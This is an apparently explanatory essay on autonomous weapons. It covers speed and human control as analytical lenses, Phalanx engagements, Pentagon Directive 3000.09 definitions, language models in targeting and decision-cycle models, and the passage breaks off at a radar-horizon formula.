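# Speed and human control as the two defining characteristics of autonomous weapons in strategic analysis

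## Autonomous weapons and the two properties analysts single out

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once a person has switched it on. Navies have used simple ones for decades, mostly guns that protect ships against missiles, and major powers, middle powers and armed groups are now developing more. Analysts of their effects on deterrence and war often focus on two properties. The weapons may let a force act faster than people can, and they may leave people with less control over what happens in battle. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described both properties in 2019.

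### A gun in automatic mode

A Gulf War engagement shows both properties. Before dawn on 25 February 1991, an Iraqi shore battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of American and British warships. One crashed into the sea soon after launch. The other flew toward the battleship USS Missouri at 605 knots, 375 feet above the water, according to *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, an entry in a volunteer-written Fandom wiki. Missouri fired chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material meant to draw a missile away.

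The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx running in automatic target-acquisition mode. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Jarrett's gun locked on to Missouri's chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, injuring nobody, and the British destroyer Gloucester shot down the Silkworm missile. The account of the stray burst comes from the wiki, but it fits with The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, which adds that the Silkworm was out of range of Jarrett's gun. Missouri's crew had also switched their own four Phalanx guns to automatic, but those guns never fired.

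A captain would let a gun work this way because the crew has so little time to respond. According to rough figures from Naval Gazing, an enthusiast's site on warships, one version of Phalanx detects targets at around 6,000 yards, takes about three seconds to react to a new one, and opens fire at 2,000 yards. A missile at the Silkworm's speed covers some 340 yards a second, which leaves about twelve seconds between detection and the first shot, and six more before the missile reaches the ship. A sailor expecting a single missile might manage to judge it hostile and give the order in twelve seconds, but a crew caught by surprise or facing several missiles at once probably would not.

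The crew of the frigate USS Stark did not ready their defences in time when an Iraqi aircraft attacked in 1987. According to the US Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, they placed their Phalanx defensive gun in standby at about 2108, during the attack. The first missile hit at 2109, and a second followed within half a minute. A lookout had seen the first missile coming and reported it to the ship's combat information centre, but nobody there told the tactical action officer, who directs the weapons.

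Margins have not grown since. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship and was seconds from impact (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*). Destroyers carry several weapons with much longer range, and the defence official who confirmed the episode to Military Times declined to explain why the ship had to use its last-ditch gun (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

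In these episodes, the speed that matters is operational speed, or how fast a force gets from detecting something to acting on it. The 605 knots is the missile's own speed. Phalanx is operationally fast because nobody has to relay a report or approve a shot.

Human control is the ability of people to determine, in advance or during use, what a weapon attacks, where and when, and to stop it. Jarrett's crew exercised some control when they chose the automatic mode, but they did not choose Missouri's chaff as a target. Their ability to stop the gun was of little use once it had started firing. Phalanx fires 3,000 rounds a minute, according to Naval Gazing, which is fifty rounds for every second someone takes to reach the switch.

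### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the only change in 2023 was to drop the word "human" before "operator". The new text still defines an operator as a person. Critics of the weapons use much the same words. The German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer quoted them near the start of a 2016 post that called for brakes on "killer robots".

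The directive's definition depends mostly on the word "select". Its glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft or a particular flotilla, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. A sailor who sets Phalanx to engage anything that approaches the ship like an anti-ship missile has specified only a class of threat. The gun selects the individual targets, so in that mode it is an autonomous weapon system. A homing missile that a pilot launches at one chosen ship is a semi-autonomous weapon system, however sophisticated its guidance, because it engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, and people dispute where it should draw its lines.

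A common shorthand places the person relative to a "loop", meaning the sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target:

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each engagement.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can veto.
- **Human out of the loop:** once the weapon is active, nobody can do either.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, a 2018 article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, maps this shorthand on to the American definition, which covers weapons with a person on the loop as well as those with a person out of it. A weapon that someone supervises and can switch off therefore still counts as autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised."

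The operator's position can also change with the task. Phalanx engages missiles automatically, with a manual override, so its operator is on the loop. An older US Navy fact file describes a later version that adds a "man-in-the-loop" system for small fast boats, helicopters and other slower threats. Boats give the operator more time to decide than missiles do, and they may be civilian fishing boats.

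American policy already treats time pressure as a reason to permit autonomy. Most new autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment, not people. The exemption therefore relies on the supervisor to control the weapon when the supervisor has the least time to act. According to the 2018 article, shrinking reaction times could make the person in or on the loop a liability.

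### Deterrence, stability and escalation

Phalanx, a gun that shoots at missiles near its own ship, barely affects the balance between great powers. Strategists worry about what would happen if far more capable weapons shared its properties. They discuss this using a small set of terms, most of which come from the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by making the expected consequences too severe. Between nuclear powers, it depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which rival countries see the balance of capabilities and intentions between them as stable, so that none needs to start or escalate a war unless it deliberately chooses one. This definition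 allows for war, but not for war that comes from pressure to move first.

Crisis stability is a narrower idea, which applies to a confrontation already under way and means that neither side gains enough from striking first to want to do so. Thomas Schelling, whom strategists still quote on this, called the nuclear balance stable only when neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first. An arms race is a longer process in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other, or for fear of what the other may be building.

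Escalation is a move to war or to a higher level of violence. Leaders may choose it, but it can also be unintended. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not mean to do because equipment malfunctions, someone makes a mistake or commanders lack full control of their forces. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally but does not know that it is crossing an adversary's red line. The four rounds that hit Missouri came from an allied ship during a war and caused no wider trouble. If they had hit a rival's ship during a standoff, they could have started an accidental escalation.

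### Horowitz's two characteristics

The two properties come from Horowitz's 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, "When Speed Kills: Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems, Deterrence and Stability". He draws on older security studies research and examples from military history, and his "lens" for examining the weapons is a pair of characteristics. They have the "potential" to make military operations faster, and to leave people with less control over the choices made in battle.

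He also presented the argument in a seminar at Oxford on 5 June 2019 (University of Oxford, *When Speed Kills*, 2019). GovAI's summary of the talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, divides the possible effects into two areas. The first is the development and deployment of the weapons, including arms races. The second is the stability of deterrence, including strategic stability, crisis instability and wartime escalation.

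Neither speed nor human control was a new subject when Horowitz wrote about them. Altmann and Sauer had used almost the same title three years earlier for *Speed Kills* (2016), which they followed with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) in the journal *Survival*. The 2018 article on international crises cites a still older argument that the pace of conflict would require people to react faster than they can. Horowitz considered speed and control together and examined how both affect rivals' behaviour.

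He chose the word "lens" carefully, and it is easy to overstate. A lens is a way for an analyst to examine a particular question, while a defining characteristic is one that a thing must have to belong to its class. Speed is not a defining characteristic, because the American definition does not mention it. A robotic submarine that loitered for a month before choosing its own target would still be an autonomous weapon system, despite being slow. Control comes closer, since the definition depends on whether an operator intervenes after activation. But the definition covers only part of control, which also includes how tightly people limit the weapon beforehand by area, time or type of target, and whether someone can call it off.

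The word "potential" weakens the claim again. A military that buys autonomous weapons may gain speed and may give up control, depending on how it builds and uses them. The phrase does not imply that it must do both or that one causes the other.

Horowitz's article also asks how speed and human control interact with a separate factor, uncertainty about military AI. This uncertainty concerns both what the technology will be able to do and how it is programmed, which is hard to inspect. The opacity of the programming affects a rival as much as the owner. A government can count an adversary's ships, but it would find it much harder to learn under what circumstances those ships will fire without human approval.

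By 2026 Horowitz had shifted his emphasis. He now cites "When Speed Kills" for the pressure that ever faster conventional war puts on national command systems, and concedes that other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, could speed up war too. He says AI is unique in combining speed with overconfidence in the machine and the handing over of judgment to an algorithm. The concern about control is now about the commander's judgment rather than the battlefield, and it applies even without an autonomous weapon, since a commander can hand over judgment to software that only gives advice.

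### Why a strategist picks these two

Other lists of what autonomy brings are longer. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) names precision, reliability, endurance and scale alongside speed and reduced human oversight. Strategy concerns how rivals act with each other in mind, so strategists have reason to focus on the properties that would change an opponent's choices.

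Horowitz has argued, in remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed may let a country win a conflict faster but may also make it lose faster. A government that expects to lose quickly if it waits has a motive to attack first. Reduced human control creates a different problem by making it harder for an opponent to infer intent from an attack. Coercion and restraint both depend on each side reading the other's acts as decisions, and a strike that nobody ordered looks much like a deliberate one to the side being attacked.

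Ethicists and lawyers ask different questions from strategic analysts. Horowitz (2016) organised an essay on the ethics of these weapons for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences around whether they can operate effectively, whether people can remain accountable for them, and whether leaving life-and-death decisions to machines undermines human dignity. Speed is not one of those three headings. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, it is wrong however long the machine takes. A lawyer would ask whether the weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian, and in 2016 Horowitz thought that a robot able to distinguish a person with a rifle from a person with a stick was still some way off. That inability would matter in court even if it never influenced a rival government's decision to go to war.

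## Narrow AI, automation and autonomy in weapons

Horowitz's two characteristics, speed and human control, apply to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. People often extend them to military AI in general, which includes much besides weapons and excludes some of the oldest autonomous weapons. The confusion usually comes from failing to distinguish how many tasks software can do from what people have authorised it to do.

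### Breadth and authority

Narrow AI performs a specific task. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gave the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing Watson as examples. They discussed general AI, which could take on almost any task, only as a future possibility. When Horowitz wrote about speed and control in 2019, he treated autonomous weapons as a use of narrow AI.

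The range of tasks an AI system can perform does not determine how much it can do without human approval. An army can use narrow image-recognition software to sort drone footage for an analyst, or put much the same software in a munition and let it choose what to hit. The software is equally narrow in both cases, but in the munition no person reviews its output before the strike. A far more general system cannot attack anything if it is only used to draft reports.

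Even careful writers blur the distinction between AI and autonomy. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article in favour of meaningful human control, DiNapoli (2026) separates the two in a footnote but admits to using the terms somewhat interchangeably, partly because the label "AI-enabled" avoids having to assess how autonomous a system is. Strategic analysis needs a clearer separation because the degree of autonomy is what is in dispute, though the looser usage may be adequate for an argument about overseeing AI in general. The Pentagon has also been imprecise. In 2021 it applied its AI ethics principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term it had not defined anywhere, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

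The table below classifies systems separately by whether they use machine learning (rows) and whether they select and engage targets on their own (columns). In machine learning, software derives its rules from training examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

| | Does not select and engage by itself | Selects and engages by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **No machine learning** | Radar-homing missile | Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode |
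| **Machine learning** | Target-recommendation system | Drone that picks its own target |

In the 2026 interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider asked Horowitz about the weapons in three of these boxes. Horowitz described the software in guns like Phalanx as deterministic, "good old-fashioned AI", and said that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

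The radar-homing missile in his example dates from the same decade. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires the missile, which flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls it after launch, but it still belongs on the left of the table because the pilot chose the radar. Horowitz added that the radar might be on the roof of a school, which the missile cannot detect.

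The drone he described was a munition with software trained on images of one type of target, such as Russian tanks. It flies to an area, compares what it sees with what it has learned, and moves on until it finds a match to attack. It is less clear how far anyone has fielded such a weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything alone, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. They later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements may be compatible, since a drone could pick its own target without planning its own route, but they leave it unclear how often a V2U chooses what it hits.

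The remaining category includes software such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, an intelligence program that helps people find and choose targets. It is a decision-support system, however advanced its machine learning is.

A weapon can therefore be autonomous without any modern AI. The Pentagon recognised this when it revised its policy in 2023. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected some future autonomous weapon systems not to use AI either.

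Most military AI is probably not an autonomous weapon. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials on ten of these projects, whose uses included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The uses listed mostly inform people, though ten projects are a small sample and identifying a target automatically could be a step towards attacking it automatically.

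### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Scharre and Horowitz traced much of the confusion to the word "autonomous", which people use for three different things: the task a machine performs on its own, the person's relation to the machine during that task, and the machine's sophistication. They treated these as independent dimensions. Earlier attempts to rank machines on a single scale of "levels of autonomy" had produced so many incompatible scales that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned the idea in 2012.

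Their clearest example compares a toaster with a landmine. Both are simple mechanical devices that run without a person in the loop once someone has set them, and they differ only in their task. Calling a machine autonomous therefore means little without specifying the function it performs alone.

The third use of "autonomous", to describe a machine's sophistication, is the least precise. Engineers often call a simple device such as a tripwire "automatic", a system that follows more complex rules "automated", and a machine that learns or behaves in ways not apparent from its code "autonomous". Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundaries between these levels. The Phalanx gun is only automated in this sense but is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, so people who disagree about whether it is autonomous may only be using the word differently.

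The rows of the table above show sophistication, and the columns combine the other two dimensions. Combining them hides some differences. For example, Phalanx, which its operator can switch off, is in the same column as drones that may be impossible to recall.

Greater sophistication can also give people more control. Scharre and Horowitz argued that guided weapons had increased human control over war, because air forces that once carpet-bombed cities could now aim at one building, or one floor of it. Better target recognition could extend this trend by making a missile more likely to hit the target a person chose. The argument applies to weapons on the left of the table, but not to a weapon that uses the same recognition software to select its own targets.

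The dimensions are also less independent in practice than in theory. A crude machine can safely choose targets only where there is little else to hit. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting from settings where civilians are mostly absent to more kinds of targets and places. A military that wants weapons to select targets in a town needs more sophisticated software than one that wants them to shoot down missiles at sea. Buying that software makes it possible to hand over the decision but does not commit the military to doing so.

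### Automatic and autonomous weapons

Altmann and Sauer draw the line between automatic and autonomous weapons differently. They describe existing defensive weapons as automatic. These weapons are stationary or mounted on ships and trailers, fire at inanimate targets, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits in fairly predictable surroundings. In their account, an autonomous weapon will operate without human control or supervision in open and changing surroundings, for a long time after activation, and against targets that may include occupied vehicles or individual people. It may also learn and adapt.

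On this view, Phalanx is a precursor to autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer could therefore write in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, while also noting that some defensive weapons had long been able to engage targets on their own. Scharre and Horowitz took a similar position in 2015. They counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised autonomous defences, but argued that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong because it would miss what was new. By 2026, however, Horowitz was describing autonomous weapons as something militaries had fielded for decades.

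The definition chosen changes what counts as evidence. If Phalanx and similar systems are autonomous weapons, there are more than forty years of experience with them, including accidents, and none of it has led to a war between major powers. If they are only precursors, almost everything strategists claim about autonomous weapons is a forecast. The longer record is useful for studying how such machines fail and how crews supervise them, but much less useful for predicting what happens when one side sends autonomous weapons to hunt for the other's forces, since guns that defend their own ship have never done that.

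Altmann and Sauer concede that many systems fall into a grey area. Their example is a defensive system that automatically targets the source of incoming fire. A system that shoots down a shell destroys an object that is already attacking. If it also fires at the gun that launched the shell, it may kill the crew, possibly in another country. The technical change could be modest, but the weapon now attacks people and begins to look offensive. Altmann and Sauer call their contrast a "helpful mental exercise", which seems about right. It shows why people worry more about future weapons, but several of the distinguishing features it uses are matters of degree, and it would be hard to write into a rule.

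### Weapons near the line

The Pentagon's definition is simpler and depends on whether an operator selected the individual target or the specific group of targets. It still puts some dissimilar weapons in the same category.

A loitering munition flies over an area searching for a target. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one it finds. The person who launches it knows what kind of target it will attack but not which one, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon system, even though it follows pre-programmed rules. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found no other loitering munition of this kind in operational use. The US Navy had one in the 1980s, a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships, but retired it in the 1990s.

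A loitering munition is still semi-autonomous if an operator watches the video feed and picks the target, however long it loiters. Some Ukrainian attack drones are harder to classify because, as Horowitz told Schneider, they can continue to a target by themselves if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre. Such a drone remains semi-autonomous while it follows the vehicle its pilot chose, but it could become autonomous in the last few seconds of its flight if it loses that vehicle and selects another from its stored list of permitted targets.

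Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, because the target is beyond the seeker's range at the firing point. U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A crew meets this condition if it fires at a ship it has located with nothing else nearby, but not if it fires the same missile along a shipping lane in the hope that it will find a target.

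The classification therefore depends on the missile's use as well as its design. Scharre and Horowitz likewise urged readers to examine doctrine and procedures alongside technical specifications. The phrase "maximize the probability" also implies that the difference is one of degree. The longer the missile flies before its seeker switches on, the further the intended target may have moved, and the more likely something else will be in its place.

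The idea of a target group is harder to apply to weapons that carry smaller weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes an American missile intended to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over enemy armour, where each would search for a vehicle and attack it. The army never fielded that version. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, so the missile would have been semi-autonomous if an operator chose the formation, even though no person would have decided which tank each submunition hit. That classification may be right for a strategist, since a person would still have decided to attack that unit.

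Decision-support systems pose the opposite difficulty, because the software may do most of the choosing while a person formally decides. If the software lists targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds, the officer has selected the targets, so a weapon that strikes them is semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, and whether such quick approval is real control is a separate question. Fighter pilots already rely on machines in a similar way. In combat beyond visual range, a pilot often has no image of the enemy aircraft and must decide from computer-processed radar data and signals that help tell friend from foe.

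If the officer stopped approving each strike and only watched, with the power to veto, the whole system would move to the right-hand column of the table, even if the software stayed the same. American planners have begun to consider such a change. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the doctrine describes as a future development. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

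### Directive 3000.09 and the argument over its definitions

The Pentagon's definitions determine who within the department must approve a weapon. Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous systems from the senior review that most new autonomous ones need. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it substantially beyond what officials approved. Commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

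The directive does not prohibit any kind of autonomous weapon. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.

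The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require someone to approve every shot, though people regularly think it does. Much of it sets out how officials should review weapons that engage without an operator's approval. Yet a department official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 revision, told Schneider that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while separate guidance and the law of war govern a commander's decision to use force.

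On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directed security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

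The order started an argument about how much needed to change. In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as software that commands one. They point out that the current test depends on the person's role in targeting, not on what the system is made of. Software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones could therefore meet it as easily as a single drone could.

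Bondar and Mande's reasoning is sound, but it may support clarifying the definition more than changing it. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz already counted the sensors, the targeting process and the communications links as part of a "weapon system", even when these were spread over several vehicles. Bondar and Mande also read their own definition more broadly than its wording, saying it would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include software that only recommends targets, and perhaps software that only tracks them, and a category that broad would lose the distinction that made it useful.

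Others wanted a smaller revision. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 version of the policy already allowed for new technology. A former official whose office worked on that version argued in War on the Rocks that the reviews use a simple checklist and that myths about the policy were discouraging the military from developing autonomous weapons.

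In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision to the directive that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Some legislators would prefer to put definitions into law, where the Pentagon could not change them alone. A bill before the U.S. Congress defines semi-autonomous weapons in terms of targets that a "human operator" has previously selected, which would restore the word "human" that the directive dropped in 2023.

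The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public text. An unpublished revision could exist, since the department changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November that calls for the new command, which will buy and use many of these weapons, to reach initial operating capability by October 2027. The memo describes the command's mission as leading the department in "autonomous warfare" by building "unmanned capabilities". Being unmanned is different from being autonomous. A person can fly an unmanned drone by remote control, and the autonomous Phalanx gun often defends a ship with hundreds of people aboard.

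### A general-purpose model in the targeting process

Horowitz's 2019 premise that autonomous weapons are a use of narrow AI suited the technology of the time. It fits less well now that militaries use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can summarise reports, write computer code and answer questions, among many other tasks. People can still do many things that these models can't, so the models are not general AI in the fullest sense, but they are not narrow either. According to NOTUS, models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

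In the table, Claude's reported role belongs with the target-recommendation systems. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about whether Claude could also be used in the more autonomous systems to the right. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon retaliated with measures that Arms Control Today calls unprecedented. A headline from about 1 October, shown with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), reported that a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting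 of the company.

Horowitz thought the dispute was unnecessary. In the Schneider interview, he agreed with Anthropic that language models are the wrong tool for autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon was not using them that way or discussing it. He objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows whether it covers only weapons that can't be stopped once they are active or also includes systems like Phalanx.

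He was probably right that no language-model weapon was at stake that spring, but a contract also governs what a customer may do later. According to the targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A company that expected such a change had reason to argue about the contract's wording beforehand.

The rules for military AI are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Directive 3000.09 incorporates the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which call for each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Testers can check a classifier that looks for one type of tank by showing it pictures of that tank and of things that resemble it. A model that both reads intelligence reports and ranks targets is much harder to test, because neither its inputs nor its tasks have clear limits.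 The Pentagon could approve the model for one use at a time, but it would still be able to do the others.

The 2019 premise still largely holds for munitions. The drones Horowitz describes carry small classifiers trained for a single purpose, and he sees no place in them for a language model. The premise is weaker for the software that directs munitions. If Bondar and Mande are right that such software can itself be the autonomous weapon, an autonomous weapon could run on a general-purpose model. To turn an advisory model into such a weapon, a military would have to connect it to the drones and stop requiring a person's approval. The drones could stay the same, in which case inspecting them would not reveal the change.

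## Operational speed and the military decision cycle

A military that stops requiring a person to approve each strike saves the time that approval would have taken. Those seconds can determine whether a missile hits a ship, but they may make no noticeable difference to a strike that takes hours to prepare for other reasons. Writers on autonomous weapons also use the word "speed" to mean at least four things, which causes part of the confusion about how much it matters.

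### Four meanings of speed

*Flight speed* is how fast a weapon travels, and autonomy has almost no effect on it. The Silkworm missile that flew towards USS Missouri would have gone just as fast however its crew had aimed it. Loitering munitions that pick their own targets are often slower than missiles that don't. An aircraft with no pilot aboard can turn harder than a human body can tolerate, but this is true of remotely controlled aircraft as well as autonomous ones.

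*Reaction time* is how long a machine takes to respond after its sensors detect something. For one version of the Phalanx gun, it is about three seconds. Some vehicle defences are quicker. According to CNAS's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020), an automated system on an armoured vehicle can identify an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, track it and fire a countermeasure before the crew knows about it. Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships, has an Auto-Special mode that shoots down incoming missiles under rules programmed in advance. Better sensors and processors shorten a machine's reaction time. Autonomy does not shorten it, but removes the wait for a human, so the weapon can respond as fast as the machine's reaction time allows.

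Operational speed refers to *cycle time*, the time a force takes to go from detecting something to acting on it. Autonomy changes it most directly, by removing the pause for human approval. Decision-support software can also shorten the cycle while keeping that approval.

*Tempo* is the rate at which a force conducts a whole campaign, measured, for example, by the number of strikes it completes in a day. It depends on fuel, ammunition, repairs, sleep and political permission, and it can rise even if no single decision gets faster. The 1,000 attacks reported for the first day of the American campaign against Iran averaged about 42 an hour. If each attack had taken twelve hours to prepare, planners could have sustained that rate by working on about 500 at once (42 × 12). Autonomy may raise tempo by letting a few people run many attacks in parallel, but analysts cannot tell from a daily total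 how long anyone spent on each attack.

### Boyd's loop and the targeting sequence

The best-known model of a decision cycle is the observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the 1970s. A fighter pilot observes another aircraft, orients himself by working out what it is doing and what that means for him, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. His action changes the situation, so he observes again. Boyd never published his theory at length, and the main source is his lecture slides, now in print in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*.

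Software helps a great deal with observation, because a computer can search thousands of images in the time an analyst takes to open one, but it can't detect what no sensor has recorded. It helps with only some parts of orientation. A program can match a radar signal to a known type of aircraft almost at once, but working out why a rival has moved its ships takes knowledge of the rival, and if the data are misleading, faster processing only produces a wrong answer sooner. Software can also list and rank options for a decision in seconds, but a person who must choose among them still needs time to understand them. Orders can be sent almost instantly, but the ships and aircraft that carry them out still need time to travel.

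Air forces use a more specific sequence when a target turns up during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It is nicknamed the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press's *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*. The sequence grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff, that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, follow and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that "engage" and "assess" were added later.

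| Step | What software can shorten | What it cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching images and signals for a possible target | The wait for a satellite or drone to pass overhead |
| Fix | Combining reports into a position and a probable identity | The wait for a second sensor, if the first is not enough |
| Track | Following the target from one image or sensor to the next | The time a target spends out of sight in a tunnel or a garage |
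| Target | Matching weapons to the target, planning routes, estimating damage | A commander's deliberation, where the rules require it |
| Engage | Sending orders and instructions to the weapon | The weapon's movement and flight |
| Assess | Comparing images from before and after the strike | The wait for smoke to clear, or for news of who was inside |

Most of the items in the right-hand column are physical. The exception is the commander's deliberation, which a military can remove by changing its rules.

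### Getting inside an opponent's cycle

Boyd's followers talk about "getting inside" an opponent's loop. Suppose, for illustration, that one force needs ten minutes to notice a change and respond to it, and its opponent changes position every six. Each response is then based on information that was already out of date when the order went out. The slower force responds late, and its commanders start to see that their orders don't fit what is happening. Boyd wanted this second effect. In a passage quoted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, the aim of operating inside the opponent's loops is to "enmesh adversary in a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder".

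Military writers often treat the decision cycle as a simple race. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* says the side with the faster cycle can "lap" the slower one. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) calls the speed of decision-making "the ultimate arbiter of victory". A review of Boyd's work published by the operations research society INFORMS (2010) objects that people often reduce his work to the claim that the shorter loop always wins, and adds that Boyd hated oversimplification.

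The objection represents Boyd fairly. He wanted forces to change quickly, but in ways that did not fit the opponent's understanding of the situation, and a predictable force does not become confusing by moving faster. In his fullest drawing of the loop, from 1995, orientation has the most influence. It draws on experience and culture as well as new information, guides what people look for, and can lead straight to action without a separate decision. This lets people who understand a situation well act without deliberating, but it also means that a misunderstanding leads to a mistake sooner.

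USS Jarrett's Phalanx mistakenly fired at chaff from USS Missouri and hit the battleship. A faster processor would only have made it fire sooner. On USS Stark, the lookout's warning never reached the officer who directed the weapons. The crew needed a better connection between observing and orienting more than they needed to think faster.

Speed still matters, but how much it matters relative to understanding depends on how hard the situation is to interpret. In a war at sea, an object that crosses the horizon just above the waves and heads for the ship at the speed of an airliner is fairly easy to interpret, so speed matters most.

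### A missile from over the horizon

A ship's radar generally cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile rises above the horizon. The distance at which that happens is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. The constant accounts for the curve of the Earth and for the way the atmosphere slightly bends radar waves downwards.

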